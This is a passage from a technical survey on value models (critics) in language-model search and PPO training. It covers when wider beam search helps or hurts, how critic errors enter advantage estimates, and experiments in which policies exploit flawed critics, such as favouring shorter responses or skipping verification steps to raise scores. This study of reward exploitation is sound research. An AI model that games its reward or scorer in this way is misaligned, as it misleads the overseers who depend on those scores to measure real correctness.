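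Suppose instead that a fixed share of the candidates is correct, however many the language model samples. If the scores of correct and incorrect candidates have equal Gaussian noise, a higher score always makes a candidate more likely to be correct. Average true value therefore rises with score, and by the identity from Gui and colleagues, selecting from more candidates always helps. A wider beam can then do harm only for some other reason, such as noisier scores for incorrect text, a scorer that favours particular mistakes, or errors that persist over several rounds.

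### Two scorers in the same search

Dalal and colleagues then ran the same search with two scorers on the 5,975 questions of MR-BEN, which cover ten subjects including mathematics, medicine and logic. One scorer used perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is under the language model that wrote it, and gave more predictable text a higher score. The other was a process reward model trained on the Math-Shepherd dataset. It is close to a value model because the dataset's labels come from sampled continuations. At width 1 the language model writes a single response, so there is no selection. The table gives accuracy in percent.

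| Language model | Scorer | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 | Change, 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Perplexity | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 | −5.4 |
| Mistral-7B | Perplexity | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 | −3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Process reward model | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 | +3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Process reward model | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 | +6.2 |
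| Mistral-7B | Process reward model | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 | +8.9 |

At width 4, replacing perplexity with the process reward model raised accuracy by 11.1 points for Llama and 12.7 for Mistral. Whether the extra computation helped therefore depended on the quality of the scorer. The drops in accuracy with perplexity are less certain than the gains with the process reward model. If the results at different widths were independent, Llama's drop would be about 1.5 standard errors and Mistral's about 1.2, while each of the three gains would be about 2. The standard errors also include differences between subjects, so a comparison within each subject might be more precise.

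Dalal and colleagues examined 25 biology questions that Mistral answered correctly at width 1 and incorrectly at width 4. The wrong answers consistently had better perplexity scores. This pattern matches exploitation, but the researchers chose these cases because the wider search had failed. In 44.3% of 2,770 selections in the same subject, the scores of the two best candidates differed by less than 0.1. Dalal and colleagues suggest checking for such narrow margins, and comparing widths 1 and 2 on a small set of problems, before running a wider search.

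The experiment does not test the formula for n̂, because Dalal and colleagues did not measure Δ or σ for either scorer and instead inferred the useful widths from the accuracies. They also did not find a width at which the process reward model starts to do harm, because one subject with one random seed already took about a week on a single GPU at width 4. Perplexity was never trained to predict correctness, so the comparison shows that a trained scorer helps, but not which training loss is best.

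They also propose subtracting the estimated bonus from the highest score, but have not tested the idea. The correction could promote a runner-up that is overrated for the same reason.

### Search against trained value models

Earlier work on translation had already tied the benefit of search to the quality of the value network. Leblond and colleagues trained separate value networks for several measures of translation quality, including BLEU, which compares a translation with a human reference, and multilingual BERTScore, which compares it with the source sentence. The BLEU network had the harder task because it had to predict similarity to a reference it was not given. Its average absolute error on unfinished translations was 0.112 on a scale from 0 to 1, and fell to 0.065 when the researchers gave it the reference in place of the source. The best weight on the value was 0.5 for BLEU and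 0.9 or 0.95 for multilingual BERTScore.

As Leblond and colleagues increased the search budget, performance on the measures that need a reference soon levelled off and then fell. On multilingual BERTScore, value-guided beam search kept improving for English to German, rising from 82.82 with one network evaluation per token to 85.79 with 300. For English to French, it stayed at about 85.8 from 50 evaluations onward. Sampling complete translations and ranking them by the actual measure kept improving, to 86.90, so the language model could still produce higher-scoring translations than the value-guided search found.

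The decline in BLEU is hard to attribute to the critic alone, because half of the scoring rule was likelihood, and maximizing likelihood can also produce bad translations. Leblond and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model's most likely translation was the empty sentence more than half the time. Still, training their value networks by classification did not guarantee steady improvement with more search.

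Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, extended the comparison to mathematical reasoning, using a PaLM 2 model on 500 competition problems from the MATH benchmark. They describe their process reward model as estimating the future reward of the base model's own policy, which makes it a critic in the sense used here. They had first trained one on human labels of GPT-4's solutions, but even best-of-n exploited it easily. They suspected this was because GPT-4's solutions differed from PaLM 2's.

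Averaged over all problems, beam search clearly beat best-of-n with small budgets, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew towards 256 samples, and it often fell below best-of-n. Snell and colleagues also divided the problems into five groups by the model's own success rate. Beam search got worse with more samples on the two easiest groups but consistently beat best-of-n on the next two. No method made much progress on the hardest group.

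Snell and colleagues' explanation is that the model already solves easy problems often, so further search mostly amplifies irrelevant features that the critic rewards. On harder problems, correct solutions are rare and guidance helps more than it hurts. Some selected solutions support this account. A few ended in repetitive steps that added no information, and others were only one or two steps long. The study did not measure the true values of the prefixes, so this is only indirect evidence of exploitation.

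Lookahead search did worst. It generates up to three more steps after each prefix before scoring it, which should make the scores more accurate. Snell and colleagues take its poor result as further evidence of exploitation by a stronger optimizer. But each prefix with three steps of lookahead uses four samples, so the search could score only a quarter as many prefixes with the same sample budget, which may explain its lower accuracy.

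### The scaling flaws of verifier-guided search

Yu and colleagues compared beam search with repeated sampling, in which the model writes independent solutions and no scorer intervenes. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of the final solutions is correct. For beam search, they trained two scorers with mean squared error: a process reward model and a critic, which they call an outcome value model.

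The table shows the percentage-point difference in coverage between search with the value model and repeated sampling. The language model is DeepSeekMath 7B, and the levels are the difficulty ratings of the MATH problems.

| Final solutions | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 |
| 32 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |

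Search was far better when each method produced one solution and worse when each produced 32, especially on hard problems. The comparison favors search, because search considered eight candidates for every solution it completed. The same reversal occurred with Mistral 7B, and with both models on the easier GSM8K problems. When Yu and colleagues kept the beam width at 8 and sampled more candidates per round, coverage did not improve and sometimes fell.

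The losses were larger on unfamiliar problems. When the researchers left Level 5 problems out of training for both the language model and the critic, the deficit at 32 solutions grew from 23.9 to 32.8 points. Search with the process reward model had an even larger deficit in most comparisons, which Yu and colleagues attribute partly to noisy and missing labels in the reward model's training data.

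The pattern seems to contradict Snell and colleagues' finding that search was most useful on fairly hard problems, but the two studies measured different things. Snell and colleagues compared the accuracy of one final answer, which a scorer had to pick under either method. Coverage counts any correct solution, even one that no scorer would pick. Diverse samples also raise coverage, and 32 solutions from a beam search may share most of their steps. Some of the lost coverage could therefore occur even with an accurate critic.

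To find the cause, Yu and colleagues had the language model finish each candidate prefix 4 times on GSM8K and 16 times on MATH. They called a prefix valid if any attempt succeeded. In 77% to 89% of failed searches, the critic rejected all the available valid prefixes in at least one round.

That share probably overstates how often the critic is at fault. If all 64 candidates in a round have a true value of 0.002, and each gets 16 attempts, there is about a 64% chance that none of the eight survivors succeeds while at least one of the 56 discarded prefixes does. The round would then count as a critic error, even though the critic's choice made no difference.

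Yu and colleagues found stronger evidence in a simpler experiment, which looked only at the first round and increased the number of candidates to 256. As the number grew, more problems had at least one valid prefix among the candidates, but the critic's success in keeping one barely improved, levelled off or fell. Ranking errors therefore matter even before they can compound over later rounds.

They also tried sampling the survivors with soft best-of-n. With λ = 0.1 and scores between 0 and 1, the best prefix is at most 1.11 times as likely to survive as the worst, so the choice is almost uniform. It still kept a valid prefix more often than taking the top eight did, by 1.6 points on GSM8K, 6.1 on MATH and 11.2 on Level 5 problems absent from training. Random survivors are more varied, which helps when a single valid prefix is enough. This result is for individual rounds, so it does not show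 that nearly random search would solve more problems.

### Failure with an exact value function

Beam search can fail even when the critic makes no errors. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty et al., 2025) proves this with an artificial example in which the language model writes a response of 20 random bits. If the first bit is 1, the reward is 1/512. If the first bit is 0, the reward is 1 when the last ten bits are all 0, and 0 otherwise.

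After a first bit of 0, random bits earn the full reward once in 1,024 attempts, so the true value is 1/1,024. After a first bit of 1, the true value is 1/512. These values stay the same through the tenth bit, so an exact critic gives every prefix that starts with 1 twice the score of every prefix that starts with 0. By the tenth bit, 512 prefixes start with 1, enough to fill any beam of width 512 or less. The search therefore discards every prefix that starts with 0, and it ends with a reward of 1/512 even though a reward of 1 was available.

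The scores were correct for a language model that continues at random, but the search would not have done so. From the eleventh bit on, the critic would have scored every wrong bit zero, so any search that had kept an opening 0 would have reached the full reward. If the scores had instead been the highest reward reachable from each prefix, a beam of width 1 would have found the best response.

The search does not meet the test for exploitation here, because the critic predicts a value of 1/512 for the selected text and the text's actual value is also 1/512. A fall in accuracy during search therefore does not prove that the search exploited its critic, and training a more accurate critic would not fix this failure.

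### Sampling with backtracking

Rohatgi and colleagues propose sampling responses instead of maximizing the score. Their target distribution gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the model times its reward. When rewards are 0 or 1, the target is the model's distribution restricted to correct responses.

With an exact value function, a sampler can reach the target one token at a time by drawing each token with probability proportional to its ordinary probability times the value of the resulting prefix. In the 20-bit example, the sampler starts with 0 one time in three and always gets the full reward when it does, so its average reward is just over 1/3. Q♯, an algorithm with a distributional critic, also uses value to guide sampling.

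Small errors in the values can still build up. Suppose a response may contain the letters a and b but not c, and the critic overrates every prefix ending in a by 10%. The sampler will choose a with probability 0.524 instead of 0.5. Over 400 letters, the average number of a's rises from 200 to about 210, a shift of about one standard deviation. Every response still obeys the rule, but the distribution drifts further from the target as responses get longer.

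The remedy is an algorithm called VGB, which can delete tokens as well as add them. At each step, it weights every possible next token by the token's ordinary probability times the critic's score for the extended prefix. It weights deleting the last token by the critic's score for the current prefix. Half the time, VGB leaves the text unchanged, which the proof requires. Otherwise, it picks a move with probability proportional to its weight.

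Suppose the critic scores a prefix at 0.8, but the scores of its possible extensions average 0.1. The weight for deleting the last token is 0.8 and the weights for adding a token sum to 0.1, so when VGB moves, it deletes with probability 0.89. The inflated score makes the sampler enter and leave the prefix too often by the same factor, so the two effects cancel. Beam search cannot delete tokens, so an overrated prefix keeps its advantage.

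Rohatgi and colleagues' main guarantee is that the completed responses can come as close to the target distribution as desired. It requires exact rewards for complete responses, such as a verifier provides, and critic scores within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value for every prefix. Critic errors within this bound increase the running time but do not bias the result. For a response of H tokens, the number of moves per run grows roughly as H² (1 + ε)⁴. A run may stop at an unfinished prefix and have to be repeated, which brings the total to about H³, though a modification reduces it to H². Even H² is a million moves for 1,000 tokens, so using chunks longer than a single token is more practical.

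A weaker guarantee holds when the critic is accurate only on average, and it does not require exact final rewards. Under this guarantee, VGB still generates most of the target distribution's responses often enough for best-of-n on its outputs to find good ones, if exact rewards are available at that stage. But the critic's error is averaged over responses from the target distribution, while ordinary critic training minimizes error on the language model's own responses. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that a small average relative error on the model's own responses is not enough for any algorithm, unless the error is exponentially small. The prefixes that matter may be so rare in those responses that errors on them hardly affect the average.

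The experiments with VGB are small. When a 500-million-parameter model wrote test cases for Python functions, VGB matched the desired distribution of lengths better than sampling without backtracking did. Its error was 70, compared with 92 for sampling without backtracking, with standard errors of about 7 to 8. The improvements generally required extra computation.

Errors also stop compounding in token-by-token sampling if the value function is consistent, which means that it is the exact value function for some reward, even if that reward is the wrong one. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model or critic, produces such a value function implicitly. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show that for a trained policy π and the reference model π_ref from which it started,

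β log [ π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ] = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

where s′ is the prefix s with token a added, r is the reward for that token and β sets the penalty for drifting from the reference model. V is the best achievable future reward after that penalty. If the reward comes only at the end, adding up the left-hand side over a partial response gives its value minus the value of the prompt. Searching for likely text under a DPO policy is therefore a form of value-guided search, once the drift penalty counts as part of the reward.

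Rafailov and colleagues report that a simple beam search meaningfully improved on the DPO policy alone. But the implicit values can be consistent and still be incorrect, and the guarantee applies to sampling, whereas beam search maximizes those values. Dalal and colleagues cite later work by Luo and colleagues (2025), which found that value functions learned implicitly during fine-tuning can be over-optimistic and make beam search worse.

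## How critic errors enter PPO advantages

Best-of-n and beam search use a critic only to choose among texts, whereas proximal policy optimization (PPO; Schulman et al., 2017) uses one to change the language model's weights. The policy writes a batch of responses, PPO estimates an advantage for every token, and the update makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Errors in the critic's prediction for the prefix before a token do little harm, but errors in its predictions for later prefixes can make PPO favour a worse token over a better one.

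### Generalized advantage estimation

Let sₜ be the prefix before token t in a response of T tokens. Writing the token turns sₜ into sₜ₊₁, so its true advantage is the change in value between the two. Putting the critic's predictions in place of the true values gives the one-step prediction error

δₜ = rₜ + V̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)

The reward rₜ is zero until the last token, which earns the response's reward R. V̂ is zero for the finished response because no reward remains. When k consecutive errors are added together, the predictions in between cancel:

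δₜ + δₜ₊₁ + … + δₜ₊ₖ₋₁ = V̂(sₜ₊ₖ) − V̂(sₜ)

If the sum runs to the end of the response, the outcome replaces the later prediction and the estimate is R − V̂(sₜ). The estimate depends heavily on the critic when the sum is short. Lengthening the sum reduces this dependence but adds noise, because the estimate then includes the effects of more later tokens.

Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) averages the sums of all lengths. The k-step sum gets weight (1 − λ)λᵏ⁻¹, and the sum that reaches the outcome gets the remaining weight, λᴰ⁻¹, where D is the number of tokens from t to the end. The error δₜ₊ₗ appears in every sum longer than l steps, and the weights of those sums add up to λˡ. The average is therefore

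Âₜ = δₜ + λ δₜ₊₁ + λ² δₜ₊₂ + …

or, written in terms of predictions and the outcome,

Âₜ = (1 − λ) Σₖ λᵏ⁻¹ V̂(sₜ₊ₖ) + λᴰ⁻¹ R − V̂(sₜ)

with k running from 1 to D − 1. The last term is the critic's role as a baseline, and the sum is its role as a stand-in for the outcome. At λ = 0.95, a common setting, the next 14 prefixes carry just over half the weight. In a response of 1,000 tokens, the outcome's weight in the first token's advantage is 0.95⁹⁹⁹, or about 6 × 10⁻²³. The critic's predictions determine practically all of that advantage.

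### The clipped update

PPO usually makes several updates from one batch. Let ρₜ be the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the batch. PPO maximizes

E[ min( ρₜ Âₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Âₜ ) ]

where clip confines the ratio to the given range. With ε = 0.2, a token that started at a probability of 0.10 and has a positive advantage stops gaining from its own term in the objective at 0.12. With a negative advantage, it stops losing at 0.08.

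Clipping limits how far one batch moves the policy, but it does not correct a wrong advantage. If a bad token's probability is multiplied by 1.2 in each of 20 successive batches, it rises from 1% to 38%.

### Why the baseline cancels at λ = 1

At λ = 1 the sum over later predictions disappears, leaving

Âₜ = R − V̂(sₜ)

The policy gradient multiplies this advantage by ∇ log π(a | s), the direction that makes the chosen token more likely. Averaged over the tokens the policy might choose at prefix s, the critic's contribution is

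Σₐ π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) V̂(s) = V̂(s) ∇ Σₐ π(a | s) = V̂(s) ∇ 1 = 0

The policy's next-token probabilities sum to one, so the gradient of their sum is zero. An error that depends only on the prefix therefore does not change the expected gradient, however large the error is.

Suppose a prefix has a true value of 0.5. The policy samples token a with probability 2/3, which leads to a value of 0.6, and token b with probability 1/3, which leads to 0.3. If the critic correctly predicts 0.5 for the prefix, the advantages at λ = 1 average +0.1 for a and −0.2 for b. If it predicts 0.9, they average −0.3 and −0.6. Both are now negative, but the expected gradient is unchanged. The two probabilities must sum to 1, so the gradient depends only on the difference between the advantages, which is still 0.3. For a policy whose only parameter is the log-odds of a over b, the expected gradient is 2/9 of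 that difference, or 0.067.

The error does add noise. With rewards of 0 or 1, the variance of the gradient from one response rises from 0.051 to 0.104, so PPO would need about twice as many responses to estimate the gradient with the same precision.

*LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) gives a more general condition. A baseline can use information beyond the prefix without changing the expected gradient if, given the prefix, that information is independent of the token the policy chooses. A critic can therefore use a reference solution that is hidden from the policy, but not the rest of the response it is evaluating. Critic predictions for later prefixes fail this condition because those prefixes contain the chosen token.

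A baseline leaves the expected objective unchanged, and *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) argues that value models resist reward hacking for this reason. The argument holds for value models used as baselines, but it does not cover predictions used in place of outcomes.

### Where practice departs from the proof

The proof averages over every token the policy might have chosen, but a real batch usually contains only one sampled token at each prefix, so critic errors can move the update from any one batch in a wrong direction. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) bounds the resulting error in the update by the critic's root-mean-square error times a measure of the size of the policy's gradients. This error in the update averages out over fresh batches, provided that the updates follow the plain gradient.

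The baseline's contributions do not quite sum to zero in PPO's updates, because PPO reuses data. Kazemnejad and colleagues split each batch of 512 responses into groups of 64 and passed over the batch twice, which gives 16 updates. After the first update, the policy differs from the one that generated the responses. The ratio ρ corrects for the changed token probabilities, and without clipping the baseline would still cancel at a given prefix if the samples were fresh. It doesn't cancel here because the policy has already adapted to these samples and because clipping removes the gradient for some tokens but not others.

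The sign of the advantage partly determines which tokens clipping affects. With rewards of 0 or 1 and λ = 1, a critic whose outputs stay between 0 and 1 cannot give a success a negative advantage or a failure a positive one. A critic with an unbounded output can do the first by predicting more than 1 and the second by predicting less than 0.

Kazemnejad and colleagues also normalized advantages by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Subtracting the mean removes an error that is the same at every prefix, but it can change the sign of an advantage. Errors that vary between prefixes remain and increase the standard deviation, which shrinks every advantage in the batch. Because the mean and standard deviation depend on the sampled tokens, normalization introduces a small bias that decreases as batches grow.

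### How λ below 1 turns an error into a reward

In the two-token example, suppose the critic correctly predicts 0.5 for the starting prefix and 0.6 after token a. After token b, it predicts 0.9, but the true value is 0.3.

| Token | True value after it | Critic's score after it | Advantage at λ = 0 | Average advantage at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0.6 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| b | 0.3 | 0.9 | +0.4 | −0.2 |

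At λ = 0 both advantages are positive, but PPO reinforces the worse token, b, more strongly. Because the probabilities must sum to one, b's probability rises and a's falls. The policy's average advantage at this prefix is 0.2. Relative to that average, a has an advantage of −0.1 and b has +0.2, which are the true advantages with their signs reversed. The expected gradient is −0.067 instead of +0.067.

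For λ between 0 and 1, the result depends on how long the overrating lasts. Suppose the critic predicts 0.9 for the first k prefixes after b and is accurate from then on. The first k predictions have a total weight of 1 − λᵏ, and everything later has weight λᵏ and averages 0.3. The expected advantage of b is therefore

0.9(1 − λᵏ) + 0.3λᵏ − 0.5 = 0.4 − 0.6λᵏ

Token b overtakes a when this exceeds 0.1, which happens once λᵏ falls below one half.

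| λ | Expected advantage of b when k = 50 | Smallest k at which b overtakes a |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.40 | 7 |
| 0.95 | +0.35 | 14 |
| 0.99 | +0.04 | 69 |
| 0.999 | −0.17 | 693 |
| 1 | −0.20 | never |

Fourteen tokens are about one line of a solution, so at λ = 0.95 even a brief overestimate by the critic can reverse the preference. At λ = 0.99 the overestimate would have to last for several sentences.

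A low λ also puts most of the penalty on the wrong token. When the critic's score later drops from 0.9 to 0.3, the token that caused the drop receives the one-step error of −0.6, and only a fraction λᵏ of it reaches b. Suppose b began an appeal to a theorem that does not apply. One continuation checks the theorem's conditions, which lowers the critic's score, and another skips the check and keeps the score at 0.9. Even if both are equally likely to reach the right answer, PPO with a low λ favours the one that skips the check.

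*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) claims that an arbitrary value function adds no bias to the policy gradient at any λ. Its derivation correctly removes the subtracted prediction, but the later predictions remain in the formula and cause the reversal in the example. Venkatraman and colleagues correctly state that with λ below 1, the gradient is unbiased if the critic is exact.

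### Correction by retraining

The example holds the critic fixed, but PPO retrains it on the policy's newest responses. As the policy writes b more often, the critic trains on more responses that pass through b. Only 30% of these succeed, so its prediction falls towards 0.3. This correction would not occur if the critic were frozen and served as the only reward.

The speed of retraining matters, as a simple model shows. Let e be the amount by which the critic overrates the prefix after b, initially 0.6. At λ = 0, b's advantage exceeds a's by e − 0.3, so PPO favours b only while e is above 0.3. If each round of retraining removes 10% of the remaining error, PPO favours a again after seven rounds. At 1% per round, this takes 69 rounds, by which time the policy may almost have stopped writing a. Recovery is then slow because the batches contain few examples of a to reinforce.

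Exploitation therefore lasts only if the policy changes faster than the critic can adapt, or if retraining does not remove the critic's error. Developers usually give the critic the higher learning rate. The critic's rate was twice the policy's in the experiments of Yuan and colleagues, four times in those of Li and colleagues, and 2.5 or five times in the language-model experiments in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026).

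The critic's training targets can also slow the correction. Many implementations fit the critic to V̂(sₜ) + Âₜ, the old prediction plus the GAE estimate. With λ = 0.95, the outcome has a weight of about 7 × 10⁻¹² in the target for a prefix 500 tokens from the end. Training then fits the critic to its own predictions at later tokens, and information about the outcome spreads backwards only gradually. Yuan and colleagues recommend λ = 1 for the critic's targets even when the policy's advantages use a lower value, which they call decoupled GAE.

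Some critic errors survive retraining without being exploitable. Suppose two continuations of a prefix have true values of 0.7 and 0.3, but the critic cannot distinguish them and gives both 0.5. It overrates the worse one by 0.2, yet at λ = 0 both receive the same advantage. The critic therefore doesn't push PPO towards the better continuation, but it doesn't push it towards the worse one either. Exploitation can last only if the critic still scores worse text above better text after training on both.

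### Evidence that critics stay inaccurate

In a comparison first published in 2024, Kazemnejad and colleagues found that their PPO critic ranked next steps poorly and often gave high values to prefixes that almost never led to a correct answer. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within 0.05 of the true value estimated by sampling. The critic's accuracy started low and rose to about 65%, while averages of nine sampled continuations were correct 70 to 90% of the time.

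They then used such sampled averages in place of the critic during training. Their 7-billion-parameter model reached PPO's best accuracy in 2.8 times fewer updates and about 1.5 times less time, even though each update took longer. Their 1.1-billion-parameter model did so in nine times fewer updates and three times less time. Besides improving the baseline, the new method replaced the response's single outcome with a sampled average for the next step, which removes noise that even a perfect baseline would leave.

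Kazemnejad and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.95 to 1, then ran PPO at λ = 1. The critic's errors mainly add noise at that setting, so the experiment shows only that the critic is inaccurate.

Li and colleagues (the study of PPO critics, not *Unlocking the Critic*) examined how a critic's predictions change within a response. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics, took 64 responses, and sampled 128 to 256 continuations from each of 19 points in every response. The sampled values often jumped between neighbouring points, while the critic's predictions barely moved and sometimes moved in the opposite direction. Li and colleagues call this value flattening. During training, the critic got better at separating successful responses from failed ones, but its predictions varied less within each response.

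They offer two explanations. At λ = 1, every prefix in a response has the same target, R, and the critic's loss on the response splits into two parts:

(1/T) Σₜ (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σₜ (vₜ − v̄)²

where vₜ is the prediction at prefix t and v̄ is the average prediction. The last part penalizes any variation within the response. Neighbouring prefixes also share almost all their tokens, so they produce similar gradients, which move their predictions together.

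The first explanation needs qualifying because squared error over many responses is still lowest at the true values. The penalty can affect how a critic learns from limited data, but it does not make flat predictions the best solution.

To address this, Li and colleagues train the critic on only three prefixes per response, at 30%, 60% and 90% of its length, plus a fourth near the end of long responses. On seven mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 37.6% to 45.6% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 48.5% to 50.5% for an 8-billion-parameter one. With three randomly chosen prefixes, the smaller model reached only 36.6%. Training on fewer prefixes was therefore not enough, and their spacing mattered, which fits the similar-gradients explanation better than the penalty explanation.

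These runs also used λ = 1, so they too show only that the critic was inaccurate. At a lower λ, flat predictions would mostly produce advantages near zero. Cases where the critic's predictions moved in the opposite direction from the sampled values would be more dangerous, because PPO would then reinforce the wrong continuation.

Critics can be inaccurate even when the policy is fixed. Shan and colleagues froze an 8-billion-parameter policy and trained critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on its outcomes, with ten random seeds for each size. The average error was similar at every size, but the error varied sharply between seeds. They suggest that some value functions need more sequential computation than one pass through a network allows, and propose a critic that writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10. Its prompt includes the policy's recent average reward, which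 helps the critic adjust as the policy changes. Other methods keep the single pass. PPO with HL-Gauss changes the loss, and AsyPPO combines several small critics.

### Measured bias in the gradient

Wei and colleagues measured how critic errors affect the update by comparing PPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has no critic and instead compares each response's reward with the average for several responses to the same prompt. They used small networks that controlled a simulated pendulum and HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. At saved points in training, they estimated the true policy gradient from about two million attempts and calculated its cosine with each method's gradient. A cosine of 1 means the two gradients point in the same direction, and −1 means they point in opposite directions, as in the two-token example at λ = 0.

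They approximate the expected cosine for a batch of B attempts as

c / √(1 + ν/B)

where c is the cosine of the method's average gradient and ν measures its noise. A larger batch reduces the effect of noise but cannot raise the cosine above c. Noise from a poor baseline therefore fades with more data, whereas bias from bootstrapping remains.

In the HalfCheetah task, every version of PPO had a lower c than GRPO from update 500 onward, and PPO's gradient was less noisy in 66 of 90 comparisons. The version that relied most on bootstrapping lost more alignment as training went on.

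On language models, Wei and colleagues compared accuracy but did not repeat these bias measurements. They adjusted λ to the length of each response so that the outcome kept a roughly constant minimum weight in the advantages. The table gives average accuracy in percent on five mathematics benchmarks for a 3-billion-parameter model.

| Responses per update | GRPO | PPO, minimum outcome weight 0.00005 | PPO, minimum outcome weight 0.14 | PPO, minimum outcome weight 0.51 |
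|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |

The heavily bootstrapped version beat GRPO with small batches but fell behind with large ones, as the formula predicts. It trailed by 2.0 and 1.2 points at the two largest batch sizes, where standard errors were about 0.2 points, so these gaps are unlikely to be chance. The other two versions matched GRPO at the largest size. In longer tasks, where a 4-billion-parameter model operated a computer terminal, both lightly bootstrapped versions beat GRPO at 128 and 512 responses per update and tied with it at 2,048.

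A cosine below 1 shows that the update points partly in the wrong direction, but it does not show exploitation, which would require the update to point towards text the critic overrates. The heavily bootstrapped model also remained far more accurate than the base model, which scored 20.0%. The bootstrapped model's critic had favourable conditions, since Wei and colleagues pretrained it, fitted it to actual outcomes and gave it the reference solutions.

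### A policy that followed its critic's error

Of these experiments, only the one by Yuan and colleagues shows a critic's error making a policy worse. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. They used two common settings, λ = 0.95 and a critic initialized from a reward model. Early in training, responses became much shorter and accuracy fell. Because the verifier checked only the final answer and there was no penalty for drift from the original model, they looked for the cause in the advantages.

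The reward model had not learned to score unfinished responses, and it gave them lower scores the earlier they were cut off. The critic's predictions therefore rose over the course of a response, and each rise added a positive one-step error. Yuan and colleagues found that advantages were more positively biased for earlier tokens, and concluded that this led the policy to write shorter responses.

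A bonus that every possible token at a prefix receives equally would cancel, just as a baseline does, but a difference in bonus between continuing and stopping would not. Suppose a prefix has a true value of 0, but the critic predicts −0.8, and its predictions then rise by 0.0002 per token. At λ = 0.95, continuing has an advantage of about 0.0002 / 0.05, or 0.004. Stopping with a guess that is right 20% of the time earns −0.6 on average, so its advantage is −0.6 + 0.8 = +0.2. PPO therefore reinforces the guess more, even though it is far worse than continuing. At λ = 1, the low prediction would only be a baseline error and would cancel.

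Yuan and colleagues tested their diagnosis by correcting the critic before starting PPO. They held the policy fixed and trained the critic on the outcomes of the policy's responses. The relation between position and advantage then largely disappeared, and the responses no longer collapsed. This is strong evidence that the critic's error caused the collapse, but they did not sample true values, so the size of the error is unknown. The collapse also fits the requirement for a lag, because the critic began with a large error and targets with λ = 0.95 passed little information about the outcome to early prefixes.

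On the AIME mathematics competition, ordinary PPO scored 5.6%, and PPO with a pretrained critic and decoupled GAE scored 41.9%. A run with pretraining but without decoupling scored 29.4%. The run without decoupling matches, on three of four measures, a run with λ = 1 for both networks, so it may not isolate the effect of pretraining at λ = 0.95.

Some bootstrapping helped once the critic was corrected. With the critic's targets kept at λ = 1, the policy scored 34.3% when its advantages used λ = 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. Kazemnejad and colleagues had found λ = 1 best, but they limited responses to 1,024 tokens, while Yuan and colleagues allowed a context of about 8,000. In a longer response, more later tokens can change the outcome, so the outcome is a noisier measure of any one token's effect. Setting λ to 1 removes the bias from bootstrapping, but on long responses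 the added noise can hurt the policy more than the bias would.

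## Training a policy against a frozen critic

In ordinary PPO, observed rewards and retraining of the critic limit the damage a bad critic can do. Freezing the critic and using its score as the only reward removes both. Experimenters can still grade every response with a verifier, without using the grades in training, to track the gap between the critic's score and true success as training proceeds.

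Training a policy against a frozen critic is the clearest available test of exploitation. The critic does not change during training, so if the gap between its value estimates and the actual returns widens, the cause must be the change in the policy's text. The test is harsher than normal use, so a critic that fails it may still do no harm as a baseline.

### A critic as the only reward

For the test in *Unlocking the Critic*, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, an open 4-billion-parameter model, on 45,000 worked mathematical solutions, then trained it for 800 steps of PPO against a verifier. The critic, which outputs a single number, learned from 563,200 marked responses during those steps. They then froze the step-800 critic and paired it with the step-700 policy, so the critic had already been trained on text from slightly more advanced versions of the policy it would reward.

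The frozen critic ranked responses well. Its AUC, averaged over responses from ten versions of the policy, was 0.960 across problems and 0.837 among attempts at the same problem. Always preferring the shorter of two attempts at the same problem would have given 0.583. Part of the critic's within-problem accuracy came from responses that hit the token limit, which are easy to rank because they are rarely correct. Among finished attempts at the same problem, its AUC was 0.746.

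All these experiments use one model family, one model size and one subject. Li and colleagues ran their recommended reward three times, with the same seed settings each time, and ran most of the alternatives once.

### Length exploitation

The critic's average score fell from 0.88 for the shortest tenth of responses to 0.13 for those at the token limit. The responses' accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.14, so the critic was about right on average at both extremes. But among responses to the same problem with the same outcome, longer ones still scored lower (a correlation of −0.43). Li and colleagues call this a bias because a policy can change the length of its responses without changing their correctness.

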